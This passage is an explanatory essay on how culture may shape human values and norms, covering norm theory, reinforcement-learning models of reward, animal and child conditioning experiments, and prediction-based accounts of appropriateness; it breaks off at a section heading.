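# How culture shapes what people value: the cultural evolution of values and norms

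## Values, norms and what it means to learn them

Societies differ in what their members think worth having. Johann Gottfried von Herder, the eighteenth-century German philosopher who first proposed the concept of culture, described the ancient Egyptians as pursuing order and security, and the Greeks as pursuing political freedom and artistic contests. Thomas Hobbes and Jean-Jacques Rousseau had pictured early humans as solitary or at war over material goods. According to Graeber (2013), in *It is value that brings universes into being*, Herder objected that in this picture everyone wants the same sort of thing, as two shepherds might want the same pasture.

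Portraits of whole nations are crude, and few researchers would now rely much on them, but the idea behind Herder's portraits survives as the hypothesis that people learn their ends from others as well as their means. Nobody disputes that children learn means from adults, such as how to fish and which plants are poisonous. It is contested whether they also learn what to want, so that a boy who grows up among warriors comes to value martial honour for itself, and not just because it brings him food, mates or safety. In *Cultural Incentive Learning*, Rigoli and Lennon (2025) defend this version of the hypothesis and criticise earlier work on values for largely neglecting the psychological mechanisms by which culture could shape what people want.

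### Values, norms and conventions

For this hypothesis, a value is something a person treats as good or bad in itself. A preference is only a disposition to choose one option over another, for any reason. For example, a commuter may prefer the early train because it gets her to work on time, without valuing early trains in themselves.

A norm is a group's standard of behaviour, and breaking it tends to bring disapproval or punishment. A sanction is any response that encourages or discourages behaviour, such as praise, a frown or imprisonment. Norms can differ between close neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) cites groups whose members cooperate only when they fight or fish, and neighbours a little way down the river who cooperate only to build houses and hold rituals. Their surroundings are the same, so the difference probably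 comes from what people in each group learned from one another. *Norm Dynamics* (Gelfand, Gavrilets and Nunn, 2024) also distinguishes descriptive norms (beliefs about what most people do) from injunctive norms (beliefs about what people should do).

A convention is a rule that each person has a selfish reason to follow once the others follow it. The philosopher David Lewis modelled conventions as solutions to coordination games, in which everyone gains by matching everyone else. A signer who invents her own signs, for example, fails to communicate. A norm of cooperation is different, because someone who expects everybody else to cooperate may do best by cheating when nobody is looking. Some shared behaviours are neither norms nor conventions. As the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri points out in *Diagnosing Norms*, people put up umbrellas in the rain whatever their friends do. Some cases are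 hard to classify. Gelfand and colleagues offer toothbrushing as an example of a convention, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) treats it as a collective habit, because people would brush whether or not they expected others to.

### Norms without believers

A group can follow a norm that reflects none of its members' values. In Bicchieri's theory, people follow a norm on condition that they expect others to follow it and to think that people ought to. Neither expectation concerns what they themselves think is good. If everyone has both expectations, everyone complies, and seeing this confirms the expectations, so the group could keep following a norm that every member dislikes.

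The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported something close to this among the Ik, hunter-gatherers whom he studied during a famine. They hunted alone so that they would not have to share a kill, and made an effort to avoid gifts that they would have to reciprocate. Their hiding suggests that they had a norm of sharing but did not value sharing.

A better-measured case comes from Saudi Arabia. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, anonymously asked 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, and 87% said yes. The researchers then paid the men for accurate guesses about how the others in their session had answered. About three quarters guessed too low, although the men came from the same neighbourhoods and many knew each other. In a national survey of about 1,500 men, 82% said yes and 92% underestimated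 the share who did. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately hold an opinion and wrongly believe that most others reject it.

The men might have been giving the answer they thought researchers wanted. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues asked half of the national sample only how many statements on a list they agreed with, which hid each man's view of any single statement. The estimate of support barely changed, at 80%. The mistaken belief also affected what the men did. In Riyadh, 23% of the men who had heard nothing about the others' answers signed their wives up for a job-matching service. The share was 9 percentage points higher among men who had learned the true count for their session.

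A minority did object to women working, so some people did value this norm. People can also think women should be allowed to work without thinking it good that they do. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely reproduced the underestimation but found markedly different patterns for questions about how women's work affects the family.

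People come to value a norm when they internalise it, which means that they follow it as an end in itself, even when nobody is watching and they gain nothing. The test is whether they would still comply without rewards, punishments or the expectations of others. Someone can fail this test and still have internalised the norm, because another end may outweigh it. A diner may feel a real pull to leave a 20% tip and still leave nothing. The sociologist Talcott Parsons thought that upbringing generally internalises a society's norms, so that people's behaviour should match what they believe they ought to do. The evidence for this is mixed at best. What people think others expect of them often predicts their behaviour better than their own convictions do, so obedience to a norm is weak evidence that anyone values it.

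### The reward function and the value function

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn by trial and error to collect reward, has precise terms for ends and means. A reward function defines what an agent treats as good or bad in itself by assigning a number to each outcome. A value function is the agent's learned estimate of how much reward a situation will lead to. In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat reward as primary because values are predictions of reward.

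Psychologists do not always use "value" this way. Rigoli and Lennon describe a child in a kitchen, for whom chocolate is worth 10 and the kitchen 0, and who will find chocolate in the fridge with probability 0.9. By Sutton and Barto's definition, the value of being in that kitchen is 9 (0.9 × 10), provided the child goes to the fridge and the short delay doesn't make the chocolate worth less. For Rigoli and Lennon it is 0, because they use "value" for the number that the reward function assigns.

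The phrase "human value function" has the same ambiguity. It can mean a learned estimate of which situations turn out well, and culture of course shapes that, since people in different places learn different things. It can also mean the reward function, and then the claim that culture shapes it is the contested hypothesis that culture changes which outcomes are good in themselves.

A small calculation brings out the difference. Suppose a child's parents praise her each time she shares a toy. Let V be her estimate of how rewarding sharing is, and let her revise it after each occasion by the rule

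V ← V + a(r − V)

where r is the reward she actually receives and a, the learning rate, sets how far she moves towards the latest evidence. The term in brackets is her surprise. With r = 1 for praise, a = 0.5 and a starting estimate of 0, the first act of sharing takes V to 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. The second takes it to 0.75 and the third to 0.875. Then the praise stops. If praise was all that made sharing rewarding, r is now 0, and V halves each time she shares. If sharing has meanwhile become an end for her, worth 1 in its own right, r stays at 1 and V keeps climbing.

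| Occasion | Praise? | V if only praise is rewarding | V if sharing has become an end by occasion 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | yes | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 4 | no | 0.438 | 0.938 |
| 5 | no | 0.219 | 0.969 |
| 6 | no | 0.109 | 0.984 |

A learned estimate of reward fades once the reward stops, but an acquired end does not, or at least not for that reason. The two are harder to tell apart in real children. The estimate, V, falls only if the child keeps sharing and notices that no one praises her; if she has no occasion to share, it stays the same. If she is praised half the time, V hovers around 0.5 indefinitely. She may also praise herself or imagine her mother's approval, in which case the reward never stopped. A child who still shares a year later may have acquired an end, but her persistence alone does not prove it.

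Graeber would object to assigning numbers to values. He argues that money puts haircuts and curtain rods on one scale, but what people call their "values" resist being measured this way, and no formula can determine how far someone may neglect her family for her art. He grants that people make such choices all the time. A modeller can reply that the numbers only summarise those choices and need not describe any calculation people make.

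### Values as things that evolve

Cultural evolution is change over time in how common socially learned traits are in a population. Social learning is learning from the behaviour, words or reactions of others. Values can change this way because people differ in what they value, pick up values from those around them, and adopt or keep some values more readily than others. Which values people keep matters as much as which they adopt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) illustrates this with a home cook who has tried dozens of recipes but keeps making only a few.

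The idea that culture evolves is older than the theory of natural selection, since historical linguists were already arguing that languages branch as species do. Its modern form dates from two books, one by Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman in 1981 and the other by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson in 1985. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, these books gave the idea a formal mathematical framework. Humans inherit genes only from their parents, but they learn from their parents (vertical transmission), unrelated adults (oblique) and their own age group (horizontal). A cultural trait can therefore spread even though those who carry it have fewer children, which has no counterpart in ordinary genetic inheritance. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman discussed the case of Italian women in the nineteenth century, whose families shrank from an average of about five children.

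Some critics reject the comparison with biology. Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin argued in 1999 that culture has nothing like reproduction or natural selection, and that describing it in those terms leaves out the real explanations, which are power and particular histories. Most researchers in the field answer that they need much less than the full analogy. They measure how common a trait is and study how the habits of individual learners make it more or less common.

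Those habits are not random. A transmission bias is a tendency to copy some traits or people more than others. Boyd and Richerson distinguished biases that depend on the trait, on the person who displays it and on how common it is; *Context congruence* adds one that depends on the setting. The main ones are:

- Content bias: people adopt a trait for what it is, because it is useful, easy or emotionally striking.
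- Conformist bias: people adopt the common trait even more often than its share of the population would lead one to expect.
- Prestige bias: people copy those whom others admire.
- Success bias: people copy those who do well at something, such as hunting or growing yams.
- Familiarity and kin bias: people copy those they know or are related to.
- Copying when uncertain: people look to others when their own knowledge runs out.
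- Context congruence: people reproduce what they learned in a setting like the present one.

Success is often hard to observe, and *Formalising prestige bias* treats prestige as a cue that learners use in those cases. Culture also affects whom people regard as worth copying. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that medieval French serfs imitated other serfs rather than nobles because they saw nobles as a different kind of person.

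These biases don't determine whether learners acquire an end or a means. Richerson and Boyd define culture as information that people acquire from others and that can affect behaviour, which covers both valuing thrift for its own sake and knowing how to save money. A model may show thrift spreading through a town without showing whether anyone there values it as an end.

### Five channels and the theories about them

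Values could pass between people through at least five channels, and a single lesson may use several. Criticism ranges from a correction or a raised eyebrow through gossip and ostracism to violence. Imitation starts early, and children copy even the pointless steps in an adult's demonstration. Gelfand and colleagues report that children still believe one should perform these steps after learning that they do nothing. Competition for status works through tokens such as honours and diplomas, which represent the worth of honourable conduct or learning. Graeber observes that people come to want the tokens themselves, and so behave honourably largely to get them. Institutions are systems of norms, which states may turn into law. Hammurabi's code, nearly four thousand years old, had 282 rules, and under one of them a son who struck his father lost his hands. Tradition passes values from one generation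 to the next, sometimes long after the circumstances that produced them have gone.

Theorists disagree about what these channels do to a person. Rigoli and Lennon argue that experience and imitation turn neutral things into acquired incentives, which people then want or avoid for their own sake. They contrast this with a model in which all ends are innate, so a hunter cares about the accuracy of his arrows only because it brings him meat. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) takes a different approach, treating values as cultural patterns that people learn by prediction. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposes that an innate drive makes the real or imagined approval of others rewarding, while culture determines what wins that approval.

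Researchers also disagree about what is innate. John Mikhail compares moral learning to learning grammar and suggests that a few specific norms may be innate, perhaps including one against intentional harm. Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich argue that the mechanisms for acquiring and obeying norms are innate, while the content of the norms comes from culture. Celia Heyes argues that even some of these mechanisms come from culture, and that children build them through general-purpose learning, much as they learn to read.

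Evidence can settle some of the disagreements between these views. If praise and criticism change only what people do, and not what they value, their behaviour should revert once the audience has gone for good. If genes account for most of the differences between people in one society, upbringing has less to explain there, though it may still explain why societies differ. Evidence could also help show whether institutions create values or only reward people for acting as if they held them. A theory of how people learn values should help to explain why some values spread while others die out. But if someone discovers that she values honour only because her neighbours did, evidence alone will not settle whether that is a reason to stop.

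## The view that culture turns neutral things into rewards

Rigoli and Lennon call their account of how people acquire goals the Cultural Incentive Learning Framework. Its central claim is that people come to want or avoid things they were once indifferent to, either because those things came with pleasure or pain or because other people pursued them.

The framework starts from innate incentives, which are outcomes that natural selection has led nearly everyone to want or avoid. Food, water, sexual partners and pain are the obvious ones. Social and cognitive motives also count. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, points out that very young children in every culture studied so far seek closeness and joint attention with adults, and that novelty often attracts them even when it brings no other benefit. Everything else starts out neutral, and three kinds of experience can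 turn a neutral thing into an acquired incentive. Rigoli and Lennon's main example is the French serf of the High Middle Ages, who may have come to value obedience to authority:

- Direct conditioned reinforcement: a neutral thing regularly comes with an innate reward or punishment and takes on some of its value. The lord punishes a serf who disobeys, and disobedience itself becomes unpleasant to him.
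- Vicarious conditioned reinforcement: the same thing happens through someone else's experience. The serf sees his neighbour punished, or hears a story about it. Rigoli and Lennon count tales such as Little Red Riding Hood, which taught the importance of being shrewd, as a major source of such lessons.
- Imitative incentive learning: a person sees what others are pursuing and starts to want it too, although he has seen no reward or punishment. The serf grows up among people who obey.

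Society determines which of these experiences a person has. The lord took part of the harvest and ran the local court, so disobeying him tended to end badly. Rigoli and Lennon call such arrangements the social structure, a deliberately vague term that covers geography, technology, the economy and law. In their diagram, an arrow runs from the social structure to direct reinforcement, and others run from the behaviour of other people to vicarious reinforcement and imitation. All three kinds of learning contribute to acquired incentives. Decisions result from these acquired incentives, innate incentives and knowledge of what leads to what. Further arrows run from decisions back to the social structure and to other people, because people's choices can change their institutions and give their neighbours something to copy.

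Rigoli and Lennon's list of what serfs valued is hypothetical, and a serf who merely feared the lord's court would have behaved the same way as one who held those values. Telling the two apart would require making the punishment irrelevant and seeing whether the serf still obeyed, and psychologists have run equivalent experiments on rats.

### The devaluation test

Something valued only as a means is worth no more than what it leads to. If a concert is cancelled, someone who wanted a ticket only to hear the music no longer has any use for it. Anyone who still wants the ticket, perhaps as a keepsake, values it for itself. The devaluation test applies this reasoning to animals. Researchers make a reward worthless to an animal, then check whether it will still work for the signal that used to predict the reward.

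*Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation* (Parkinson and colleagues, 2005) reports the experiment the framework relies on most. Rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then gave them the sugar water with lithium chloride, which made them sick and put them off the sugar water. Finally, the rats got a lever that produced the cue but no sugar water. They pressed it repeatedly, though they would have had no reason to if they had wanted the cue only as a way to get sugar water.

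Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007) knew of only that one earlier test when they wrote *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*. They used 40 rats, 11 of them in the main version of their own test. The rats worked more for a cue that had signalled flavoured pellets than for a control cue (p = 0.043), and whether the researchers had since put them off the pellets made no significant difference. With so few rats, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it does not show that the cue kept all of its value.

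Thinking of a particular food can also be enough to make a cue motivating. Burke and colleagues trained five other rats with a new cue that signalled which flavour of pellet was coming, but not that something good was coming, because another cue already predicted an equally tasty pellet. The rats worked for the new cue as well. Devaluing a food also sometimes changes the appeal of its cue. In *Sign-tracking behavior is sensitive to outcome devaluation in a devaluation context-dependent manner*, Amaya, Stott and Smith (2020) found that rats' attraction to a lever that signals food depended on the food's value, in a way that varied with where the devaluation had taken place.

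Even a clean result from this test would rule out only the kind of means that an animal pursues by thinking ahead. An agent might be rewarded only by sugar and revise its estimates as the child who was praised for sharing did. Pairing the cue with sugar gives the cue a high estimate. If sickness then makes sugar worthless while the cue is absent, the cue's estimate stays high. The agent will work for the cue, as the rats did, although the cue has never entered its reward function. The estimate falls only when the cue keeps arriving without sugar.

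Rigoli reports that animals such as rats also gradually lose interest in an acquired incentive if they keep encountering it without any innate reward. We would expect this if the incentive's value were a learned estimate of reward, but not if the animals valued it as an end in itself.

Rigoli considers a version of this objection, that a stored estimate (a "cached value") cannot by definition be part of the reward function. Rigoli finds this too strict, because if ends can be learned at all, stored values must be able to become part of the reward function. A value that fades may also not be gone. A conditioned response that has died out in one cage can return in another, though nobody has established whether acquired incentives do the same. Rigoli's argument allows cached values to become ends, but the rat experiments are just as consistent with an outdated estimate.

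For some values, the distinction may make little practical difference. A serf who always obeys never discovers that the lord has stopped punishing disobedience, so his aversion to disobeying could last all his life even if he never comes to value obedience for its own sake.

### Learning by watching

If people could acquire ends only through their own rewards and punishments, culture would have to train each person separately, which would be much slower than having them learn by watching others. The main experiment on vicarious reinforcement dates from 1976 and used 36 preschool children. Some earned rewards that followed a green light, some watched other children do so, and a control group did neither. Afterwards, the first two groups were more likely than the control group to choose an action that turned on the light, even though it no longer brought any reward. Rigoli concedes that this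 does not show the light had become an end for those who watched, because no one has run a devaluation test on vicarious learning.

Rigoli and Lennon also say there is no evidence of vicarious reinforcement in other species, though they add that systematic comparisons are lacking. Research on rats is more mixed than this suggests. In *Observing a trained demonstrator influences associative appetitive learning in rats*, rats did not learn that a light meant food just by watching a trained rat respond to it. But *Vicarious reward unblocks associative learning about novel cues in male rats* reports that rats did learn about a new cue when it came with an extra reward for a partner, and that the effect disappeared when the partner was absent.

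The evidence for imitative incentive learning comes mostly from preschools. Greer and Singer-Dudek (2008), in *The Emergence of Conditioned Reinforcement from Observation*, worked with six children aged three to five. At first the children would work for food but not for a small plastic disc (for one child, a piece of string). Each child then did a task next to another child, with a partition that let the participant see the other child receiving discs but not what that child was doing. The participant received no discs, however well he or she did. Afterwards, discs improved all six children's performance on familiar tasks and helped them learn new ones. In another version of the procedure, three four-year-olds observed metal washers instead, and the washers still worked as rewards six to ten weeks later.

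Rigoli calls this and similar studies the most compelling evidence for imitative incentive learning, partly because the observers supposedly took no action that could have brought them reward or punishment. But Greer and Singer-Dudek report that the observers were also working, and got no discs while the child beside them collected some. The observers may have wanted fair treatment, or whatever the other child had. The researchers also continued the sessions until each observer repeatedly asked for discs or tried to take them. Every observer therefore wanted discs before the final test began, so the experiment cannot show how often watching alone would make a child want them.

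Later experiments help to separate the effect of watching others receive something from the effect of going without it. In *Peer presence and the emergence of conditioned reinforcement from observation*, three preschoolers were at first indifferent to strings and toothpicks. Putting these in a cup in front of an empty chair, out of the child's reach, did not make them rewarding, but putting them in front of another child did. Singer-Dudek, Chang and Longano compared adult and child recipients, again with three preschoolers, and found an effect only with children. In both experiments the condition with another child came second, after the participants had already gone without for several sessions, so accumulated frustration could explain some of the effect.

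If the difference between adults and children is real, it is hard to explain with a theory of how culture passes between generations. Rigoli and Lennon expect people to adopt the goals of those who resemble them, but also of those who have high status or intend to teach. An adult in a preschool has more status than a four-year-old and is more likely to be teaching.

Experiments with adults raise other difficulties. In one that Rigoli discusses, people chose between smaller sums of money now and larger sums later, then made the same choices for a partner while learning what the partner preferred. When they chose for themselves again, their preferences had moved towards the partner's. But the partner's feedback could have acted as praise or criticism, in which case the shift was ordinary reinforcement. In another experiment, reading about someone pursuing money made people pursue it more, but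 only if they already cared about money. If watching others created new ends, one would expect the opposite.

Honour and generosity are also very different from plastic discs. Rigoli suggests that people could come to value them by generalising, but makes clear that this is speculation. For example, someone whose family approves when she attends services, wears traditional clothes and defers to her parents may infer that these all show respect for tradition, and then pursue that in new situations.

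### Copying without new ends

Computer simulations in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues, 2026) showed that a learner can come to resemble an expert without acquiring new goals. The agents searched a grid of 100 squares with walls and four possible reward sites, worth 0, 25, 50 and 75 points on average. They lost a point for each move that earned nothing. For the first ten rounds, some learners could watch an expert that had trained for 120 rounds. The expert then left, and all the learners continued alone for ten more rounds.

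None of the learners tried to work out what the expert wanted. "Decision-biasing" learners tended to move towards wherever the expert was. "Value-shaping" learners added a bonus to their estimate of any action they saw the expert take:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + κ

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in square s, and κ is the size of the bonus. A third group learned alone. Each group had a "model-free" version, which only stored value estimates, and a "model-based" version, which also built a map of where each move led and used it to plan.

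Over 1,000 simulations, every kind of learner that could watch the expert did better during training than any that learned alone. After the expert left, the value-shapers kept up their performance. The model-free decision-biasers' performance dropped sharply, to below that of model-free learners that had never seen an expert, because the decision-biasers had learned little about the grid away from the expert's paths. The model-based decision-biasers improved until they overtook the value-shapers. Except for the model-free decision-biasers, learners that had watched the expert ended up with value estimates closer to the expert's than learners that had been alone did.

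The learners acquired better estimates of where to find reward. They and the expert had the same reward function throughout, so the expert had no new end to pass on. When Keßler and colleagues swapped the values of two sites after training, nearly all the learners performed worse at first, but the model-based ones adapted and recovered. A learner who had come to value the old site for its own sake would have had a reason to keep visiting it.

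The simulations do not show how people usually learn, because they involve no people and Keßler and colleagues did not include learners that infer an expert's goals. But they do show that a learner's resemblance to the person they copy is weak evidence for the framework. A daughter who copies her mother's thrift will have many of the same experiences and may reach the same estimate of how useful saving is. Both could then praise thrift equally warmly without valuing it for itself.

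### Whether learned goals are only means

Some theorists of cultural evolution think learned goals generally work like this. Rigoli and Lennon cite Manvir Singh, who argues that people select cultural traits, from technology to magic and ritual, for how well they deliver payoffs that genes determine. The related model in which a hunter cares about accurate arrows only for the meat allows for intermediate payoffs, so he can choose between two designs by their accuracy without thinking about meat each time. Rigoli and Lennon think instead that accuracy can become an end in itself.

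The two views make different predictions if the game disappears and the hunter knows it. He should stop caring about accuracy if it was only a means to meat, but go on practising if it has become an end. Even if he goes on, someone on Singh's side could reply that the hunter enjoys the skill or likes to be admired for it, and that these are innate rewards too. The more innate rewards a theorist allows, the easier it is to explain an apparent end as a means, and Rigoli and Lennon's list already includes social and cognitive ones. A hunter might also carry on with a useless ritual because he wrongly believes it works.

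Rigoli and Lennon offer a reason why evolution might have produced creatures that acquire ends, or come to value new things for their own sake. Working out how each action eventually leads to food or safety takes a lot of thought, just as a chess player cannot follow every line to checkmate. Treating whatever usually leads to food as good in itself takes less thought. The drawback is that people may go on pursuing something after it has stopped being useful. This makes acquired ends plausible, but a hunter who used accuracy as a subgoal and dropped it when it stopped being useful would save nearly as much thought.

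Someone who copies a prestigious person's haircut may come to like the haircut for itself, which would make it a new end, or he may just want people to like him. Rigoli and Lennon, who give this example, concede that nobody knows whether, or in which situations, imitating admired people creates new ends.

### Why values change, and why they change slowly

Rigoli and Lennon also use their framework to explain how a population's values change over time. When the social structure changes, some people find that different things bring reward or punishment, and they acquire new ends. Most people have not yet had these experiences, so anyone who imitates the majority will pick up the old values. Reinforcement therefore changes values, while imitation slows the change. This may lead to a period of conflict, as perhaps happened in the English textile industry early in the Industrial Revolution, when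 some employers embraced innovation and efficiency while a larger number kept to the guilds' values of tradition and regulation. Imitation could also preserve a taboo long after observing it has stopped bringing any other reward.

Rigoli and Lennon think the combination of reinforcement and imitation is useful. Reinforcement keeps people's values in line with whatever currently brings food and safety, while imitation stops people from abandoning values that have worked fairly well and keeps the group cooperating.

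They give no figures for this, but a simple model shows what it implies. Suppose that each year 10% of those who hold an old value switch to a new one because of their own experience. Without imitation, the new value has a majority by the end of the seventh year. Now suppose that each year, after these switches, a random 5% of the population adopts whatever value most people held at the start of that year. The new value then takes until the end of the tenth year to reach a majority. If 10% imitate instead, its year-end share never reaches a majority and levels off at about 47%. Imitation slows the change only while most of the people being copied hold the old value, and speeds it up once most of them hold the new one.

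The Black Death is Rigoli and Lennon's main historical example. It killed about a third of Europe's population, which made labour scarce and let the surviving peasants bargain much harder with their landlords. According to the historians they cite, peasants then came to value freedom and autonomy, revolted often in the following decades, and helped to end serfdom in many places. Rigoli and Lennon call this a passive pathway, since the peasants did not cause the change that altered their values. In an active pathway, a group's own behaviour changes society, which then changes the group's values. For example, Max Weber argued that Protestants who valued thrift helped to build capitalism, and others have added that capitalism then made them desire luxury goods and free trade.

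The revolts can be explained without any change in values. Peasants may have wanted freedom all along and rebelled once the plague gave them a chance of getting it, much as many Saudi men privately supported women working before they learned that others did too. Comparing generations might help to decide between this explanation and a change in values. Rigoli notes that people seem to acquire most of their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and largely keep them afterwards. If so, a new love of freedom should have been strongest among those who grew up after the plague, whereas better bargaining power would have emboldened their parents just as much.

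## The view that values are cultural patterns learned by prediction

A child can learn much of a language by prediction. She guesses the next word, hears the actual one and adjusts, without needing a reward for guessing right. Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, proposed in 2023 that people pick up most of their values in a similar way, by absorbing how those around them talk about good and bad behaviour. If so, a French serf learned to value obedience less from his lord's punishments than from years of hearing his neighbours call some people dutiful and others wicked.

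Millidge still thinks reward is needed to turn a concept into a motive. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) argues that prediction alone, without reward, can explain both what people do and what they prefer.

### From concept to value

In Millidge's picture of the brain, the cortex builds a model of the world by predicting what the senses will deliver next, and this model comes to include concepts such as honour and justice. The basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, learn by trial and error from reward. Five steps lead from there to values:

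1. Reward builds habits tied to particular situations, known as shards. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke.
2. People talk about one another's behaviour and reflect on it, and concepts such as generosity take shape. Anyone who learns to predict this talk learns the concepts too.
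3. The concepts become prominent in people's minds, because parents teach them and everyone uses them to judge others.
4. The brain attaches reward or punishment to the concepts. It does so easily because they are prominent and because people already use them alongside words such as "good" and "right".
5. People form habits of thinking and acting that put the concepts into practice.

Whether culture changes people's ends depends on the fourth step. An anthropologist studying another society's code of honour can complete the first three steps, and accurately predict which acts its members will admire, without caring about honour herself.

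Millidge proposes a mechanism for the fourth step. The cortex sends signals to the areas that produce dopamine, a brain chemical that carries information about reward, so it can alter what a person finds rewarding. Millidge thinks this is why people fear a real snake but not a photograph of one. In the same way, recognising an act as generous could produce a reward. The child whose parents stopped praising her for sharing would then still get some reward each time she shared.

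It is less clear that she would then value generosity as an end in itself. Millidge describes the brain as learning how much reward to expect from each concept, which is closer to Sutton and Barto's value function than to their reward function. Millidge thinks experience corrects these expectations slowly, but calls the proposal speculative and offers no experiment to distinguish a slowly fading expectation from a new end.

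### When basic needs are met

Hunger, thirst and danger give people strong signals about what to do. Someone with a full fridge gets few of these signals but still has to decide how to spend the day. According to Millidge, people then ask what they *should* do, and what comes to mind is what their culture has taught them to expect. Cultural roles should therefore guide people most when life is comfortable, and lose their influence when following them would mean losing food or safety.

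The Ik, who avoided sharing meat during a famine, fit this prediction fairly well, but other cases do not. Leibo and colleagues mention a bloody religious conflict over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three, in which dissenters accepted persecution and great danger rather than give up their cultural practice.

Steven Byrnes objects that a person who is neither hungry nor cold still wants status, and that impressing one's friends is as basic a reward as eating. Millidge agrees that status is a basic reward, but replies that people pursue it through whatever their society values. This reply leaves culture a large role, but it weakens the argument about comfort. If people want status even when they are well fed, a comfortable life still offers frequent rewards, and comfort alone would not make culture the main influence on what they value.

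In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the text of a talk, Millidge also argues from the amount of information people receive. They take in vastly more from their culture than from reward, and nobody is born with a drive towards utilitarianism. People learn such philosophies from others, after generations of thinkers have refined them. But the amount of information in a lesson doesn't determine how much it changes what someone wants. Food poisoning from oysters conveys far less information than a shelf of cookbooks, but it can put a person off oysters for years.

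Millidge also argues in the talk that competition favours values that help people cooperate, whereas comfort mostly lets values drift. This is compatible with the earlier proposal, which is about how people absorb their culture's values, because it is about which values the culture comes to have.

### How approval spreads from one idea to another

Millidge pictures concepts as points in a space where concepts that people often mention together lie close to each other. The brain gives nearby concepts similar ratings, so people can come to approve of an idea when it moves closer to one they already approve of.

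Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that a person's rating of each concept is its first coordinate. Her country is at (1, 0) and a proposed import tax is at (0, 1), so she loves her country, rating it 1, and is indifferent to the tax, rating it 0. Politicians then mention the two together until the tax has moved a quarter of the way towards her country, to (0.25, 0.75). She now rates the tax 0.25, although nobody has rewarded her for supporting it or given her a reason to.

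Millidge uses this process to explain why people's opinions on logically unrelated issues are correlated, and why even mindless repetition of a slogan can work. But the correlation has other possible explanations, such as that a patriotic person trusts patriotic politicians on other matters too, or wants to agree with her friends. An experimenter could test Millidge's explanation by pairing ideas in anonymous text that no group has endorsed, and checking whether approval of one idea still spreads to the other.

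The geometry also has a consequence that Millidge does not discuss. If repeated pairing moves both concepts toward each other, the concept of her country moves to (0.75, 0.25), and her rating of it drops to 0.75. Politicians who link every policy to the flag should then slowly make people like the flag less. If experiments found that approval spreads to the policies without this loss, the brain would have to be doing more than moving the two points closer together.

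### What a person such as I does

Leibo and colleagues treat part of the brain as if it worked like a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. In their account, people decide what to do by completing a pattern, as if they were answering three questions, though not necessarily in words: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person like me do in a situation like this?

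Suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on the table. The likely completion is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she probably eats the banana. If she remembers that eating apples is forbidden, she becomes less likely to eat one on any occasion. She doesn't need a memory to stop her from eating the plate, because a network trained on human language would almost never predict that she would.

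Alice's network assigns probability p(a | c) to action a in context c, which includes what she sees and the memories she recalls. The model represents her liking for apples only as a sentence she remembers, and it has no number for how good the apple is.

Leibo and colleagues define behaviour as normative when a "generically conventional" pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. They call a pattern conventional if people repeat it because of precedent. This is broader than Lewis's definition because it doesn't require anyone to gain by matching everyone else. They call a pattern generic if it holds among strangers. Two friends who take turns paying for dinner have a convention, but not a norm in this sense.

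Suppose a woman in a cinema wants to tell her friend something during the film. She recognises the situation and her role as a member of the audience, and the most likely completion is that she whispers. A visitor from a town where people chat through films might have a network that at first gives a probability of 0.6 to talking normally and 0.3 to whispering. After he hears someone shush a man two rows ahead, the probabilities might change to 0.1 and 0.8, so he has learned what people do there without being punished himself.

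*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, a 2026 restatement of the theory, defines a sanction as information from other people that reverses which of two actions is more likely, as the shushing did for the visitor. This definition alone is too broad, because it would include a friend's warning of rain that changes whether someone is likely to take an umbrella. The paper also describes sanctions as conveying approval or disapproval. That would exclude the warning, but it requires a person to be able to recognise approval.

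The theory aims to explain five regularities in how norms work. The table applies each one to the cinema and shows how a reward-based theory could also explain it.

| Regularity | In the cinema | Explanation by pattern completion | Explanation by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms depend on context | The woman shouts if she sees smoke | The situation and her role are part of the pattern | Smoke changes what each action leads to |
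| Their content is largely arbitrary | Audiences elsewhere talk during films | People follow precedent, whatever it happens to be | Several arrangements can be stable, and history selects one |
| People mostly follow them automatically | She whispers without thinking about it | Repetition has built the response into her network | She has a stored estimate that whispering turns out well |
| They can change quickly | Audiences might come to tolerate phones | New behaviour sets new precedents | People change what they expect of one another |
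| Sanctions maintain them | People shush those who talk | Sanctions show everyone what is acceptable | Sanctions make talking costly |

Pattern completion can explain the last row with almost no extra assumptions, because the definition of a norm already includes sanctions. Both explanations work for the other rows.

### Norms people can state and norms they can't

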